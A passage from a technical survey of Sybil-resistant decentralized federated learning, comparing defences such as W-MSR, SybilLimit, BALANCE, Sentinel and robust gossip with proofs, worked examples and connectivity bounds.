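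The cap is more useful when something else limits the number of identities. If puzzles limit the attacker to 20 Sybils, the cap limits it to 160 attack edges, so $\varphi$, which is an average, cannot exceed about 1.6. The attacker could still use those 160 edges to give 32 honest nodes five Sybil neighbours each, and five is a majority of the nine inputs at a node with eight neighbours. A guarantee for every honest node therefore needs a limit on the number of Sybils around each one, which neither the cap nor the puzzles provide.

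Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate the effect of edges from that of identities in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits on three random graphs, each with 4 attackers among 20 nodes. Edges between attackers and honest nodes made up 16%, 22% and 32% of all edges. Under an attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean, the highest test error at any honest node using that rule was 39%, 55% and 87%, respectively. With the median, it was 41%, 62% and 88%.

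### Dense, distributed and sparse attacks

Werthenbach and Pouwelse divide Sybil attacks into three cases by density. In a dense attack, $\varphi \ge 2$, and every honest node has at least two Sybil neighbours. In a distributed attack, $\varphi$ lies between 2 and a small value $\epsilon$, which they do not specify, so at least one honest node has fewer than two Sybil neighbours. In a sparse attack, $\varphi \le \epsilon$, and most honest nodes have no Sybil neighbours.

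The threshold of two matters for defences that detect Sybils by their similarity to each other, because a node with only one Sybil neighbour has no second Sybil to compare it with. For the sparse case, Werthenbach and Pouwelse rely on honest nodes to dilute the poisoned model by retraining and averaging it at every step, so its influence should fade with distance.

These descriptions are true only if the attacker spreads its edges evenly. Eight Sybils with eight edges each give $\varphi = 0.65$, which looks like a mild distributed attack, but the same 64 edges could instead fill every neighbor slot of eight honest nodes.

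### Enforcing the cap and getting round it

Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest enforcing the cap with latency measurements and random walks, which might reveal a Sybil with 20 connections. The attacker can then replace it with three Sybils that have seven, seven and six connections, so even perfect enforcement would leave the number of attack edges unchanged. All three can run on the same machine and send the same model.

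Werthenbach and Pouwelse also suggest that a cap may arise naturally, because internet connections have limited bandwidth. This would constrain the attacker's machine however many identities it runs, but the limit is loose for small models. Their clothing-image classifier has 7,850 parameters, or about 31 kilobytes, so sending it over 396 attack edges takes about 12 megabytes per round, which a home connection can easily handle. Bandwidth would constrain the attacker much more for models with billions of parameters.

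The cap restrains an attacker who has only one identity, such as a real participant who turns malicious, because that attacker can directly reach at most eight honest nodes.

### A limit at every honest node

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied how nodes can agree on a number when each knows only its neighbours. They distinguish three limits on the attacker:

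- **F-total:** the whole network contains at most $F$ Byzantine nodes.
- **F-local:** every honest node has at most $F$ Byzantine neighbours.
- **f-fraction local:** at most a fraction $f$ of every honest node's neighbours are Byzantine.

With unit weights, the F-local model requires the Byzantine weight $b(i)$ to be at most $F$ at every honest node. It allows any number of Sybils. At $F = 1$, each of the 99 honest nodes could be connected to a different Sybil, and thousands more Sybils could be connected only to other Sybils.

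Their algorithm, W-MSR, has three steps. In each round, an honest node:

1. collects its neighbours' values and sorts them;
2. discards the $F$ largest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$, and does the same with the smallest of those below it;
3. moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

Suppose $F = 1$ and a node holding 10 has neighbours that hold 11, 12, 15 and 100. It discards 100. No value is below its own, so it discards nothing else and moves to 12, the average of 10, 11, 12 and 15. The trimmed mean would also discard the 10, which is the node's own value and the only one guaranteed to be honest.

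If the F-local condition holds, every honest value stays within the range of the honest starting values, whatever the graph. A value above this range must come from an attacker, and an honest node has at most $F$ attackers as neighbours, so it discards all of these values. The same is true of values below the range.

A single extra attack edge can break this guarantee. Suppose that in the example network at $\varphi = 1$, with one Sybil at every honest node, all honest nodes hold 12 and all Sybils send 100. With $F = 1$, every honest node discards the 100 and stays at 12. Now one honest node with six honest neighbours accepts a second Sybil, which raises the density only from 1 to 1.01. This node discards one 100 and keeps the other, so it moves to $(7 \times 12 + 100)/8 = 23$. Its honest neighbours discard the 100 from their own Sybils but keep the 23, so their values rise too. The increase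 then spreads to their neighbours, and if the averaging continues without any training, all 99 honest nodes approach 100.

### Agreement needs more than the local limit

Nodes can stay in range without ever agreeing. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight honest nodes in two groups of four. Each node is connected to every other node in its own group and to two nodes in the other, so an attacker would have to remove five nodes to disconnect the network. One group holds the value $a$, the other holds $b$, and $F = 2$. Every node receives exactly two values that differ from its own and discards both, so the groups never agree, even though no node is attacking.

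LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a different graph property, $r$-robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty, disjoint groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with $r$ or more neighbours outside its group. That node cannot discard every value it receives from outside. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) proves that W-MSR leads to agreement under the F-local model if the honest subgraph is $(F+1)$-robust.

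A second sufficient condition is that the whole network, attackers included, is $(2F+1)$-robust. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes this strict requirement as a trade-off for using an algorithm that needs few resources to run, and notes that some $2F$-robust networks fail. The condition is also awkward to use against Sybils, because an attacker can violate it just by adding two Sybils with one neighbour each, which may do no harm. The condition on the honest subgraph does not have this problem.

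Here the cap on degree works against the defenders. In an $(F+1)$-robust honest subgraph, every honest node needs at least $F+1$ honest neighbours. This follows from comparing one node with the set of all the others. No node in that set has more than one neighbour outside it, so the single node must have at least $F+1$. If it also has $F$ Sybil neighbours, its degree must be at least $2F+1$, so with a cap of eight, $F$ can be at most 3. At $\varphi = 4$, every honest node in the example network has four Sybil neighbours and at most four honest ones. It would need five honest neighbours, so the condition fails, even though a node with eight neighbours still has a bare honest majority when it counts itself.

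W-MSR's guarantee is also weaker than a training method needs. The nodes agree on a value within the range of the honest nodes' values, but it may be far from their average, and the theorem covers only averaging, with no training steps in between. The bound by Gaucher and colleagues does cover training, and it combines the same local number with the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph.

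### Admission through a social network

The F-local model assumes a limit on Sybil neighbours but includes no mechanism to enforce it. Friendships might provide one, because gaining many people's trust is harder than creating many accounts. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed using the network of trust between users to decide which identities to accept. Each edge in this network represents a real-world relationship between two people. The attacker can create any number of Sybils and connect them to each other freely, but needs an honest person's trust for every attack edge.

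The Sybils therefore sit behind a bottleneck of few edges, and a random walk that starts at an honest node seldom passes through it. With $g$ attack edges and $n$ honest nodes, a walk of $l$ steps from a random honest node crosses an attack edge with a probability of at most $gl/n$. SybilGuard uses this as follows:

1. Each node fixes a random pairing between the edges by which a route can arrive and those by which it leaves. A route that arrives by a given edge always leaves by the same one, so two routes that cross an edge in the same direction stay together from then on.
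2. Each node sends out one route, with a length on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$, and registers its public key with the nodes along the way.
3. An honest node accepts a stranger if their two routes meet and the node at the meeting point has the stranger's key on record.

Two honest routes almost always intersect, by the birthday paradox, because each contains about $\sqrt{n}$ nodes drawn roughly at random. A Sybil's route must cross an attack edge to intersect an honest one. All routes that cross the same attack edge merge and differ only in how many steps they have left, which can take fewer than $l$ values. SybilGuard allows only one key for each value, so it accepts fewer than $l$ Sybils per attack edge.

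Yu, Gibbons and colleagues report in *SybilLimit* (2008) that SybilGuard still accepts almost 2,000 Sybils per attack edge in a simulated network of a million honest nodes, so an attacker needs only about 500 attack edges for its Sybils to outnumber the honest nodes. Their improved protocol, also called SybilLimit, replaces the single long route with many short ones, which are much less likely to reach the Sybils, and compares only their last edges. With 100 attack edges among a million nodes, the probability of reaching the Sybils is at most 20% for a route of 2,000 steps and 0.2% for one of 20. SybilLimit accepted about 10 Sybils per attack edge, so the attacker needed almost 100,000 attack edges to win a majority. The paper also proves that no protocol of this type can push the number of accepted Sybils per attack edge towards zero, and that SybilLimit is within a factor of $\log n$ of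 the best possible.

### Do social networks mix fast enough?

Both protocols assume that the honest network is fast mixing, meaning that after about $\log n$ steps, the end of a random walk hardly depends on where it started. If honest people form separate communities, a short walk tends to stay in the community where it began. Honest nodes in other communities are then as hard to reach as Sybils, and the protocol may reject them.

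Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption was controversial, because social networks are known to form communities. They tested it on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science publications, the largest with nearly a million nodes. Walks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps. Later measurements showed that the assumption fails in some other real social networks. Researchers also found that defences of this kind in effect detect the community around a trusted node. They are therefore weakest where communities are well defined, and an attacker can improve its chances by befriending people in the right community. In 2011, the editor who introduced Yu's tutorial in *Distributed Computing Column 43* still saw a need to understand the graph properties of social networks better.

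The guarantee also assumes a fixed network, but friendships form and end over time, and an attacker can rearrange its Sybils' connections. In later simulations, attackers who did this greatly weakened SybilLimit.

Network size is also a problem for decentralized learning. SybilLimit tolerates roughly 100,000 attack edges among a million honest nodes, which corresponds to $\varphi = 0.1$, well below the densities of 1 and 4 in the example network. With only 99 honest nodes, a single attack edge gives a ten-step walk up to a 10% chance of reaching a Sybil.

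SybilLimit also restricts the number of Sybils in the whole system, but not who their neighbours are. If the learning network is separate from the social network and Sybils can choose their neighbours, the ten Sybils admitted through one attack edge can fill all eight places around a victim.

The alternative is to train over the friendship graph, so that people exchange models only with those they trust. The number of Sybils that are behind an attack edge then hardly matters, because each edge carries one model per round. The F-local condition holds if nobody has befriended more than $F$ Sybils. This is the most direct way to get the limit the theorems need, but it relies on the judgement of every user, including the most trusting. It also requires training on a graph with communities, where averaging may be slow.

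### Nodes surrounded by Sybils

In an eclipse attack, the attacker occupies all of a node's neighbour slots, so everything the node receives comes from the attacker. Newcomers are an obvious target because they have no honest neighbours yet. Werthenbach and Pouwelse exclude eclipse attacks by assuming that every node has at least one honest neighbour. They took this assumption from FoolsGold, which needs an honest model as a baseline for measuring how similar the others are.

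One honest neighbour is too few for a rule that relies on an honest majority. If the other seven neighbours are Sybils, the attacker controls the median.

A nearly eclipsed node, with a single honest neighbour, may be worse for the rest of the network than one that is completely eclipsed. A completely eclipsed node has no honest neighbours to infect, so the attacker gains one model and the network loses one node's data. A nearly eclipsed node passes the attacker's influence on to its honest neighbour, which counts the node as honest.

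An eclipsed node has no honest information except its own data, so no defence can guarantee it a better result than training alone. A node with a few honest neighbours could do better, but only if it can recognize them without a vote. For this it can use the model it has just trained and its private data, since the attacker cannot tamper with either.

### BALANCE: distance from the node's own model

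BALANCE, the defence that Fang and colleagues propose, compares each neighbour's model with the node's own. In round $t$ of $T$, node $i$ accepts the model $w_j$ if

$$\|w_i - w_j\| \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \|w_i\|$$

It averages the accepted models, then sets its new model to $\alpha$ times its own model plus $(1-\alpha)$ times that average. With the default settings of $\gamma = 0.3$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the permitted distance shrinks from 30% to 11% of the model's size during training.

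At first, a node holding 12 accepts values from 8.4 to 15.6. If its neighbours hold 10, 11, 15 and 100, it rejects the 100 and stays at 12. Near the end of training, it accepts only values from about 10.7 to 13.3, so it keeps just the 11 and moves to 11.5. The number of Sybils does not affect which models the node accepts, and the node does not need to know that number.

An eclipsed node is still in danger. If eight Sybils all send 15.6, the node's value rises from 12 to 13.8 in one round, and the range of values it accepts in the next round rises too. If the Sybils always send the largest acceptable value early in training, the node's value quadruples in ten rounds unless its own training pulls it back.

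Fang and colleagues prove that this damage is bounded. If the loss $\ell$ is strongly convex, then every honest node's expected excess loss after $T$ rounds is at most

$$(1-\mu\eta)^T\big(\ell(w_i^0) - \ell^*\big) + \frac{2L\eta\sigma^2}{\mu} + \frac{2\gamma\rho\psi(1-\alpha)}{\mu\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ and $L$ describe the curvature of the loss, $\sigma$ is the gradient noise, and $\rho$ and $\psi$ are limits on the size of the honest gradients and models. The first term disappears with training. The second comes from noise and would be there if the node trained alone. The third is the price of listening to neighbours. It is zero when $\alpha = 1$, which means ignoring them.

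The theorem therefore shows no benefit from collaboration, and the bound is lowest for a node that trains alone. This is because the theorem assumes that every node's gradients are correct on average for the whole population's data, so each node could find the best model by itself. Fang and colleagues call a connected honest subgraph critical because it rules out eclipse attacks, but their proof never uses this condition. The bound also covers an eclipsed node, since it treats every accepted model as if an attacker had sent it.

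The third term is also very large at the default settings. The assumptions alone imply that the excess loss is at most $\rho^2/2\mu$, and the third term is smaller than this only if $\gamma(1-\alpha)\psi < \eta\rho/4$. The BALANCE theorem requires $\eta \le 1/4L$, and the gradients cannot exceed $2L\psi$ if the best model is no larger than $\psi$, so $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ must be below $1/8$. The default value is 0.15, so the bound adds nothing to what the assumptions imply. A proof that accounted for the shrinking distance might give a tighter bound.

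The experiments are much more encouraging than the theorem. Fang and colleagues used 20 nodes, 4 of them attackers, with ten neighbours each, and gave each node mostly images of one digit. The highest test error at any honest node was 29% when nodes trained alone. With BALANCE it was 10% to 11% under every attack, about the same as plain averaging without an attacker. With median aggregation it reached 66% under the worst attacks. BALANCE's highest error was 12% on a ring, where each node has only two neighbours and four attackers split the honest nodes into separate groups unless all four attackers are next to each other.

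When each node had only three of the ten digits, the worst error with BALANCE was 14%. A node training alone could not have learned the other seven digits, so its error would have been about 70%. The large gain from collaboration here comes from differences between the nodes' data, which the theorem assumes do not exist.

Fang and colleagues also report that BALANCE withstood an attack designed against it when 80% of the nodes were malicious. Only four nodes were honest, so each of them had at most three honest neighbours out of ten. This is good evidence that the method does not need an honest majority, at least against an attacker that slightly alters honest models.

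The evidence on backdoors is weaker. The attack succeeded on only 1% of the targeted images, but the attackers had multiplied their models by 20, the number of nodes, to give them more influence, which made the models easy to reject by distance. Sybils gain influence through numbers, so they don't need to scale their models, and an unscaled backdoored model might well fall inside the permitted range.

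### Sentinel: loss on the node's own data

Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, in *Sentinel: An Aggregation Function to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning* (unrelated to the defence for pipeline stages of the same name), add a test on private data. A node first rejects neighbours' models that point in a very different direction from its own. It then measures the loss of the remaining models on a few hundred of its own held-out examples. A model that does at least as well as its own gets full weight, and the weight falls exponentially as the loss increases, down to zero below a threshold. Finally, the node is supposed to shrink models that are larger than its own. (The printed formula has the fraction upside down and would shrink the small ones.)

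The test on private data makes some attacks harder, because an attacker that pushes an eclipsed node's model in a harmful direction must also keep the loss on the node's own examples low. The attacker can still freely manipulate the model's behavior on inputs that those examples do not cover, including backdoor triggers and classes the node has never seen.

Feng and colleagues proved no theorem about Sentinel, but they tested it on ten nodes, all connected to each other, with 10%, 50% or 80% of them malicious. When all nodes had similar data, Sentinel stayed close to its attack-free performance against most attacks, even at 80%. But they did not compare it with each node training alone. Each node had 6,000 images of handwritten digits, which is probably enough to train a good classifier without help. A node that rejected all its neighbours might have scored almost as well, so the result does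 not show that Sentinel finds the two honest nodes among the ten.

With uneven data, Sentinel performed badly even without an attacker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its F1 score was 0.448, compared with 0.599 for plain averaging and 0.636 for the trimmed mean. Feng and colleagues blame the filters, which reject honest nodes whose data are unusual. BALANCE did not have this problem in its paper's tests, but they did not include CIFAR-10 and used many more training rounds.

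To avoid doing worse than it would alone, a node can train a second model without using its neighbours' models, then keep whichever of the two performs better on held-out examples. This doubles the training work and protects even an eclipsed node, as far as those examples can measure. When data are distributed very unevenly across nodes, however, the model trained alone will score better on the node's own examples, and the node may discard a better model that recognizes classes it has never seen.

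## Bounds set by the communication graph

A training guarantee needs a limit on the Sybils around each honest node and good connections among the honest nodes. Gaucher and colleagues combine these requirements in one inequality, which compares the Byzantine weight $b(i)$ with the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ of the honest subgraph.

### Algebraic connectivity

A graph's Laplacian is a matrix with one row and one column per node. The diagonal entry for node $i$ is the total weight of its edges, the entry for two neighbours $i$ and $j$ is $-w_{ij}$, and all other entries are zero. Three nodes in a line, with unit weights, have the Laplacian

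$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Laplacian of a line of three nodes has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always 0, and $\mu_2$ is the second-smallest, which is 1 here. Joining the two ends of the line makes a triangle, which has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, so $\mu_2$ rises to 3.

An equivalent definition is easier to interpret. Give every node a number, so that the numbers add up to zero but are not all zero. Then

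$$\mu_2 = \min_x \frac{\sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The numbers $-1, 0, 1$ give $2/2 = 1$, the minimum, on the line and $6/2 = 3$ on the triangle. When $\mu_2$ is low, the nodes can disagree widely overall even though each one hardly differs from its neighbours, so gossip makes only small corrections.

Any choice of numbers gives an upper limit on $\mu_2$. If a cut through $e$ unit-weight edges divides the graph into groups of $p$ and $q$ nodes, then $\mu_2 \le e(p+q)/(pq)$. For two groups of 50 nodes joined by a single edge, the limit is $100/2500 = 0.04$, no matter how many edges each group has inside it.

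### Robust gossip

Ordinary gossip moves a node by the weighted sum of its differences from its neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues keep this form but replace the sum with a robust rule $F$:

$$x_i^+ = x_i - \eta\, F\big((w_{ij},\, x_i - x_j)_{j}\big)$$

They apply the rule to the differences because a robust average of the neighbours' models themselves is a biased estimate of the network's average when the graph is sparse and the nodes' data differ.

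Let $b$ be an upper limit on $b(i)$ for every honest node, and write $z_j$ for $x_i - x_j$. The rule is a robust summation with quality $\rho$ if

$$\Big\|F - \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij} z_j\Big\|^2 \le \rho\, b \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij}\|z_j\|^2$$

whatever the attackers send. A lower $\rho$ is better. If a node already agrees with all its honest neighbours, the right-hand side is zero and the attackers cannot move it at all.

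Gaucher and colleagues prove that robust gossip works if $2\rho b < \mu_2$. With a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/\mu_{\max}$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the honest subgraph's Laplacian, each gossip step multiplies the average squared distance between the honest models and their initial mean by at most $1 - \eta(\mu_2 - 2\rho b)$.

The proof treats the update as ordinary gossip among honest nodes plus an error at each node. Let $D$ be the weighted sum of squared differences over all honest edges.

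1. Without errors, gossip would reduce the total squared disagreement by at least $\eta D$.
2. Adding up the robust summation condition over all honest nodes shows that the squared errors total at most $2\rho b D$. The 2 appears because each edge counts once at each end.
3. The errors add back at most $\eta/\mu_2$ times that total. The worst case is when they all push along the graph's weakest cut, where gossip corrects disagreement most slowly.

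The net reduction is therefore at least $\eta D(1 - 2\rho b/\mu_2)$, which is positive exactly when $2\rho b < \mu_2$.

### A clipping rule that nodes can compute

Gaucher and colleagues recommend a rule called CS₊, which shortens the largest differences between a node's model and its neighbours' models. With unit weights, the node uses the length of the $2b$-th largest difference as a threshold, shortens every longer difference to that length, and adds up all the differences, shortened or not.

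Suppose a node holds 12, its neighbours hold 10, 11, 15 and 100, the neighbour holding 100 is a Sybil, and $b = 1$. The neighbours' distances from 12 are 2, 1, 3 and 88, so the threshold is 3 and the Sybil's 100 counts as 15. With $\eta = 1/5$, the node moves to $12 + (-2 - 1 + 3 + 3)/5 = 12.6$. Plain gossip would move it to 29.6, and gossip without the Sybil would leave it at 12.

This rule has $\rho = 2$. Clipping affects neighbours with a total weight of $2b$, and attackers account for at most $b$ of that, so honest neighbours account for between $b$ and $2b$. In the error estimate, the clipped honest differences can therefore offset the attackers' clipped contributions, and the upper limit of $2b$ on the honest neighbours' clipped weight gives $\rho = 2$. The condition for convergence becomes $4b < \mu_2$.

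A simpler rule discards the $b$ largest differences and adds up the rest. In the example, it leaves the node at 12, which is a better result. However, its proven $\rho$ is 4, so it needs $8b < \mu_2$. Gaucher and colleagues also show that clipping would reach $\rho = 1$ if each node knew which neighbours were honest when setting its threshold, but nobody has found a usable rule that achieves this.

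If honest nodes wait for every neighbour, Sybils can also stall training by sending nothing. To avoid this, a node can proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most $b$. In the basic proof this doubles $\rho$, so the clipping rule needs $8b < \mu_2$.

The main difference from the earlier ClippedGossip method is the clipping threshold. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) also clip each neighbour's difference from the node's own model, and they were the first to prove convergence to within an error floor on general graphs under standard assumptions. However, their theorem sets the threshold from the average squared distance to the honest neighbours. To compute it, a node would have to know which neighbours are honest, and then it would not need to clip. Their experiments use a different threshold that nodes can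 compute, but no theorem covers it.

Gaucher and colleagues show that the older threshold only has $\rho = 4$, even with this hidden knowledge. The original analysis was stricter still, requiring $cb \le \gamma\mu_2$ for some large constant $c$, where $\gamma = \mu_2/\mu_{\max}$. On a ring of 99 nodes, $\gamma$ is about 0.001, which makes the bound on $b$ about a thousand times smaller even before dividing by $c$. Another method, IOS, required $8b\sqrt{n} \le \mu_2$ for $n$ honest nodes. With 99 fully connected honest nodes, that allows one Sybil neighbour per node, compared with 24 for CS₊.

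To compare the rules, Gaucher and colleagues connected two groups of 13 honest nodes so that $\mu_2 = 16$, which guarantees that CS₊ is robust up to $b = 3$. They raised $b$ from 1 to 11 while training on handwritten digits and in a separate averaging task. The rules failed in the order the theory predicts, and CS₊ was the most robust, though the training runs used only one random seed.

### Why no algorithm can do better than 2b < μ₂

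A network of 150 nodes is divided into three groups of 50. Every node is connected to all others in its group and to one partner in each of the other two groups. One whole group is Byzantine, but the honest nodes have no information about which one. Each honest node has 50 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, so $b = 1$. Fifty edges join the two honest groups, so the cut bound gives $\mu_2 \le 50 \times 100/2500 = 2$, which is also the exact value. The network therefore lies exactly at $2b = \mu_2$.

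Suppose the nodes in group A hold 0, their partners in B report 0, and their partners in C report 1. If C is Byzantine, all honest nodes already agree on 0, and a robust algorithm has to leave them there. If B is Byzantine instead, A's nodes receive the same messages, so they must also stay at 0. Now suppose A and B are honest and hold 0 and 1 respectively, while C is Byzantine and reports 0 to A and 1 to B. By the same reasoning, A stays at 0 and B stays at 1 however much they communicate.

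Gaucher and colleagues use this construction to prove that if $2b \ge \mu_2$, no algorithm can guarantee progress on every graph with those values of $b$ and $\mu_2$. The argument still holds if the groups are made larger, even if each honest node has a thousand honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour.

The attacker equivocates here, since C reports different values to A and B. Banning equivocation does not help either if the attacker can create identities without limit. Suppose four groups of 50 nodes, A, B, C and D, form a ring, with each node linked to one partner in each adjacent group. A and B hold 0, C and D hold 1, and every node, including any Sybils, follows the protocol and sends the same messages to all its neighbours. If only A and B are honest, they must stay at 0, and if only C and D are honest, they must stay at 1. If only B and C are honest, B still stays at 0 because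 it observes the same messages as in the first case, and C stays at 1 because it observes the same messages as in the second. The attacker needs only 100 Sybils for this, with one attack edge each.

On a badly connected graph, an attacker with only two attack edges can force an error of at least 0.25 when honest values range from 0 to 1. He and colleagues consider two equal-sized, fully connected groups, A and B, with a single edge between them and one Byzantine node linked to both. All nodes in A hold 0. In the first case, B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to connect A to another group like B whose nodes all hold 1. In the second, B holds 1 and the attacker's imaginary group holds 0. The two cases look the same from A, but the honest average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so A's error is at least 0.25 in one of them. The imaginary group is a Sybil region, although He and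 colleagues set Sybil attacks aside as a separate issue.

### The bound for 99 honest nodes

If every node in a graph has $d$ neighbours, then $\mu_2 = d - \lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix (1 for each pair of neighbours, 0 elsewhere). Friedman (2002), in *A Proof of Alon's Second Eigenvalue Conjecture and Related Problems*, showed that for large random graphs of this kind, $\lambda_2$ is almost certainly at most slightly above $2\sqrt{d-1}$. With eight honest neighbours per node, $\mu_2$ is therefore about $8 - 2\sqrt{7} \approx 2.7$.

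The correction for a graph of only 99 nodes is small and usually favourable. *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular Graphs* (Huang, McKenzie and Yau, 2024) works out how $\lambda_2$ fluctuates around $2\sqrt{d-1}$. From that result, *Lecture Notes on Edge Universality for Random Regular Graphs* (2026) derives that $\lambda_2$ falls below this value in about 83% of large graphs. By the same formula, the typical $\mu_2$ is roughly 0.1 higher for 99 nodes with eight neighbours each.

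The table shows how many Sybil neighbours every honest node may have, with unit weights:

| Connections among the 99 honest nodes | $\mu_2$ | Theoretical limit, $2b < \mu_2$ | Practical rule, $4b < \mu_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 99 | 49 | 24 |
| random, 12 honest neighbours each | 5.4 | 2 | 1 |
| random, 11 honest neighbours each | 4.7 | 2 | 1 |
| random, 8 honest neighbours each | 2.7 | 1 | 0 |
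| random, 7 honest neighbours each | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| ring | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

Since 99 × 11 and 99 × 7 are odd, one node in each of those graphs must have one more or one fewer neighbour than the others. At ten honest neighbours the formula gives exactly 4, so a random graph would probably just meet the practical rule for one Sybil.

On a complete graph, the limits are again one third and one fifth of all nodes. The limits are much weaker on sparse graphs, where the practical rule has no guarantee even for a node with eight honest neighbours and one Sybil neighbour.

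The example network is worse connected than a random graph, because Werthenbach and Pouwelse joined points that lie near each other. A 10 by 10 grid, with each node linked to the nodes around it, including diagonally, is a reasonable stand-in. If each node is assigned its column number minus 5.5, the squared differences across edges sum to 252, because each of the 252 edges between adjacent columns contributes 1. The squared values sum to 825, so $\mu_2$ is at most $252/825 \approx 0.31$. With one Sybil neighbour, the guarantee requires a $\mu_2$ above 2. The example network is therefore very probably outside the guarantee at $\varphi = 1$, under any aggregation rule. The same is true at $\varphi = 0.1$, because $b$ is a maximum, and a single honest node with one Sybil neighbour is enough to make it 1.

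### A cap on degree is a cap on tolerance

Cutting a single honest node off from the other 98 gives another limit on $\mu_2$. If that node has $h$ honest neighbours, the cut bound is $\mu_2 \le \frac{99}{98}h$. A cap on degree therefore limits $\mu_2$ too, and Sybils use up part of the cap. With a cap of 8, a node with $b$ Sybil neighbours has at most $8 - b$ honest ones, so the theoretical condition requires

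$$2b < \tfrac{99}{98}(8 - b)$$

This allows at most two Sybil neighbours, however the designers connect the honest nodes. With $4b$, the limit is at most one. When every honest node has four Sybil neighbours ($\varphi = 4$), no arrangement of the example network's edges can satisfy the condition. For a general cap $d$, the limits are about $d/3$ and $d/5$, so the thresholds of one third and one fifth also apply to the Sybil share of each node's neighbours.

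Large networks face a tighter limit. *Random Discrete Matrices* cites a theorem by Nilli that if a graph with $d$ neighbours per node has two edges at a distance of at least $2k + 2$, then $\lambda_2$ is at least $2\sqrt{d-1}\,\big(1 - \frac{1}{k+1}\big)$. In a large network with a fixed degree, some edges must be far apart, so $k$ is large and $\mu_2$ cannot be much above $d - 2\sqrt{d-1}$. Random graphs come close to this limit. With eight neighbours per node, the limit is about 2.7, too low for the practical rule to tolerate even one Sybil. At 99 nodes Nilli's bound is too weak to matter, so a carefully designed small network might outperform a random one.

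### Drift below the breakdown point

Even where the condition holds, the guarantee may permit a large error. Take the random graph with 12 honest neighbours and one Sybil neighbour per node. With the practical rule, the ratio $\delta = 2\rho b/\mu_2$ is 0.75 and $\gamma$ is 0.29. One gossip step is certain to reduce the average squared distance from the initial mean by at least 7%. Repeating the step makes the honest nodes agree, but the attackers can pull them in the same direction every time. The bound on this drift is

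$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma\delta}}{1 - \sqrt{1 - \gamma(1 - \delta)}}$$

in units of the honest models' initial standard deviation. In this graph it comes to about 12. On the complete graph it is a quarter of a standard deviation with one Sybil neighbour per node, and 64 with 24.

The drift becomes the error floor in training. With several gossip steps between gradient computations, the floor is of order $\delta\zeta^2/\gamma(1 - \delta)$ in the main statement by Gaucher and colleagues, but their proof has $(1 - \delta)^2$ in the denominator. The squared version is safer to use because the drift bound it rests on also has the square. In the 12-neighbour graph, the square raises the floor from about $10\,\zeta^2$ to about $40\,\zeta^2$, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Training on this graph also takes on the order of 14 gossip steps per gradient computation, and in each step every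 node sends its model to all its neighbours.

With a single gossip step, the bound on the floor is of order $\zeta^2/\gamma^2(1-\delta)^2$, or about $190\,\zeta^2$ in the same graph. This bound does not go to zero as the attackers disappear. Decentralized training converges without attackers, so the bound must overstate the true floor. The corresponding bound for ClippedGossip does go to zero. In averaging experiments by He and colleagues, ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to the ratio of the attackers' largest share of a node's weights to the square of the spectral gap, a related measure of connectivity. Neither quantity predicted the error on its own.

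### What failing the condition means

The impossibility theorem shows that for any values of $b$ and $\mu_2$ with $2b \ge \mu_2$, there is a graph with those values on which every algorithm fails, but not that this happens on every such graph. If a real network has $\mu_2 = 0.31$ and one Sybil neighbour per node, no guarantee based only on $b$ and $\mu_2$ covers it, but an attack will not necessarily succeed. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on some other property of the graph might allow more attackers on particular networks.

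The $r$-robustness of LeBlanc and colleagues is one such property. In one example graph, the 99 honest nodes are numbered and each is connected to the next two. Using the node numbers, shifted to average zero, as a test vector shows that $\mu_2$ is at most 0.006, so one Sybil neighbour per node is more than 300 times the limit. Yet the graph is 2-robust. Its first three nodes are all connected to each other, which makes them 2-robust, and adding a node with two links to existing ones preserves the property. The W-MSR algorithm with $F = 1$ will therefore bring all the honest nodes to agreement within the range of their starting values.

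This doesn't contradict the theorem, because agreeing on a value within the range of the nodes' initial values is a different goal from staying close to their average. If 98 nodes hold 0 and one holds 1, they may all end up close to 1, much further from their initial average than most of them began. Gaucher and colleagues would like to see a link between $r$-robustness and $\mu_2$, but network designers cannot yet convert one into the other.

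The properties $r$-robustness and $\mu_2$ also respond differently to lost connections. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which uses $r$-robustness to design communication networks for language-model agents, includes the rule that if every node in an $r$-robust graph ignores up to $k$ neighbours, the remaining graph is $(r-k)$-robust. Under W-MSR, each node ignores at most $2F$ neighbours, so a $(2F+1)$-robust network remains 1-robust and always keeps enough connections. There is no equally simple rule for $\mu_2$, because its change depends on which edges are lost.

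A single number may also be a crude summary of a graph. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (2026) reports that Takezawa and colleagues found that bounds for training without attackers can be far too pessimistic when based only on the spectral gap, and that they derived a better bound from all the eigenvalues. The proof for robust gossip has the same weakness because it assumes that all the attackers' errors fall along the weakest cut. Sybils whose edges are all on one side of that cut might do less harm.

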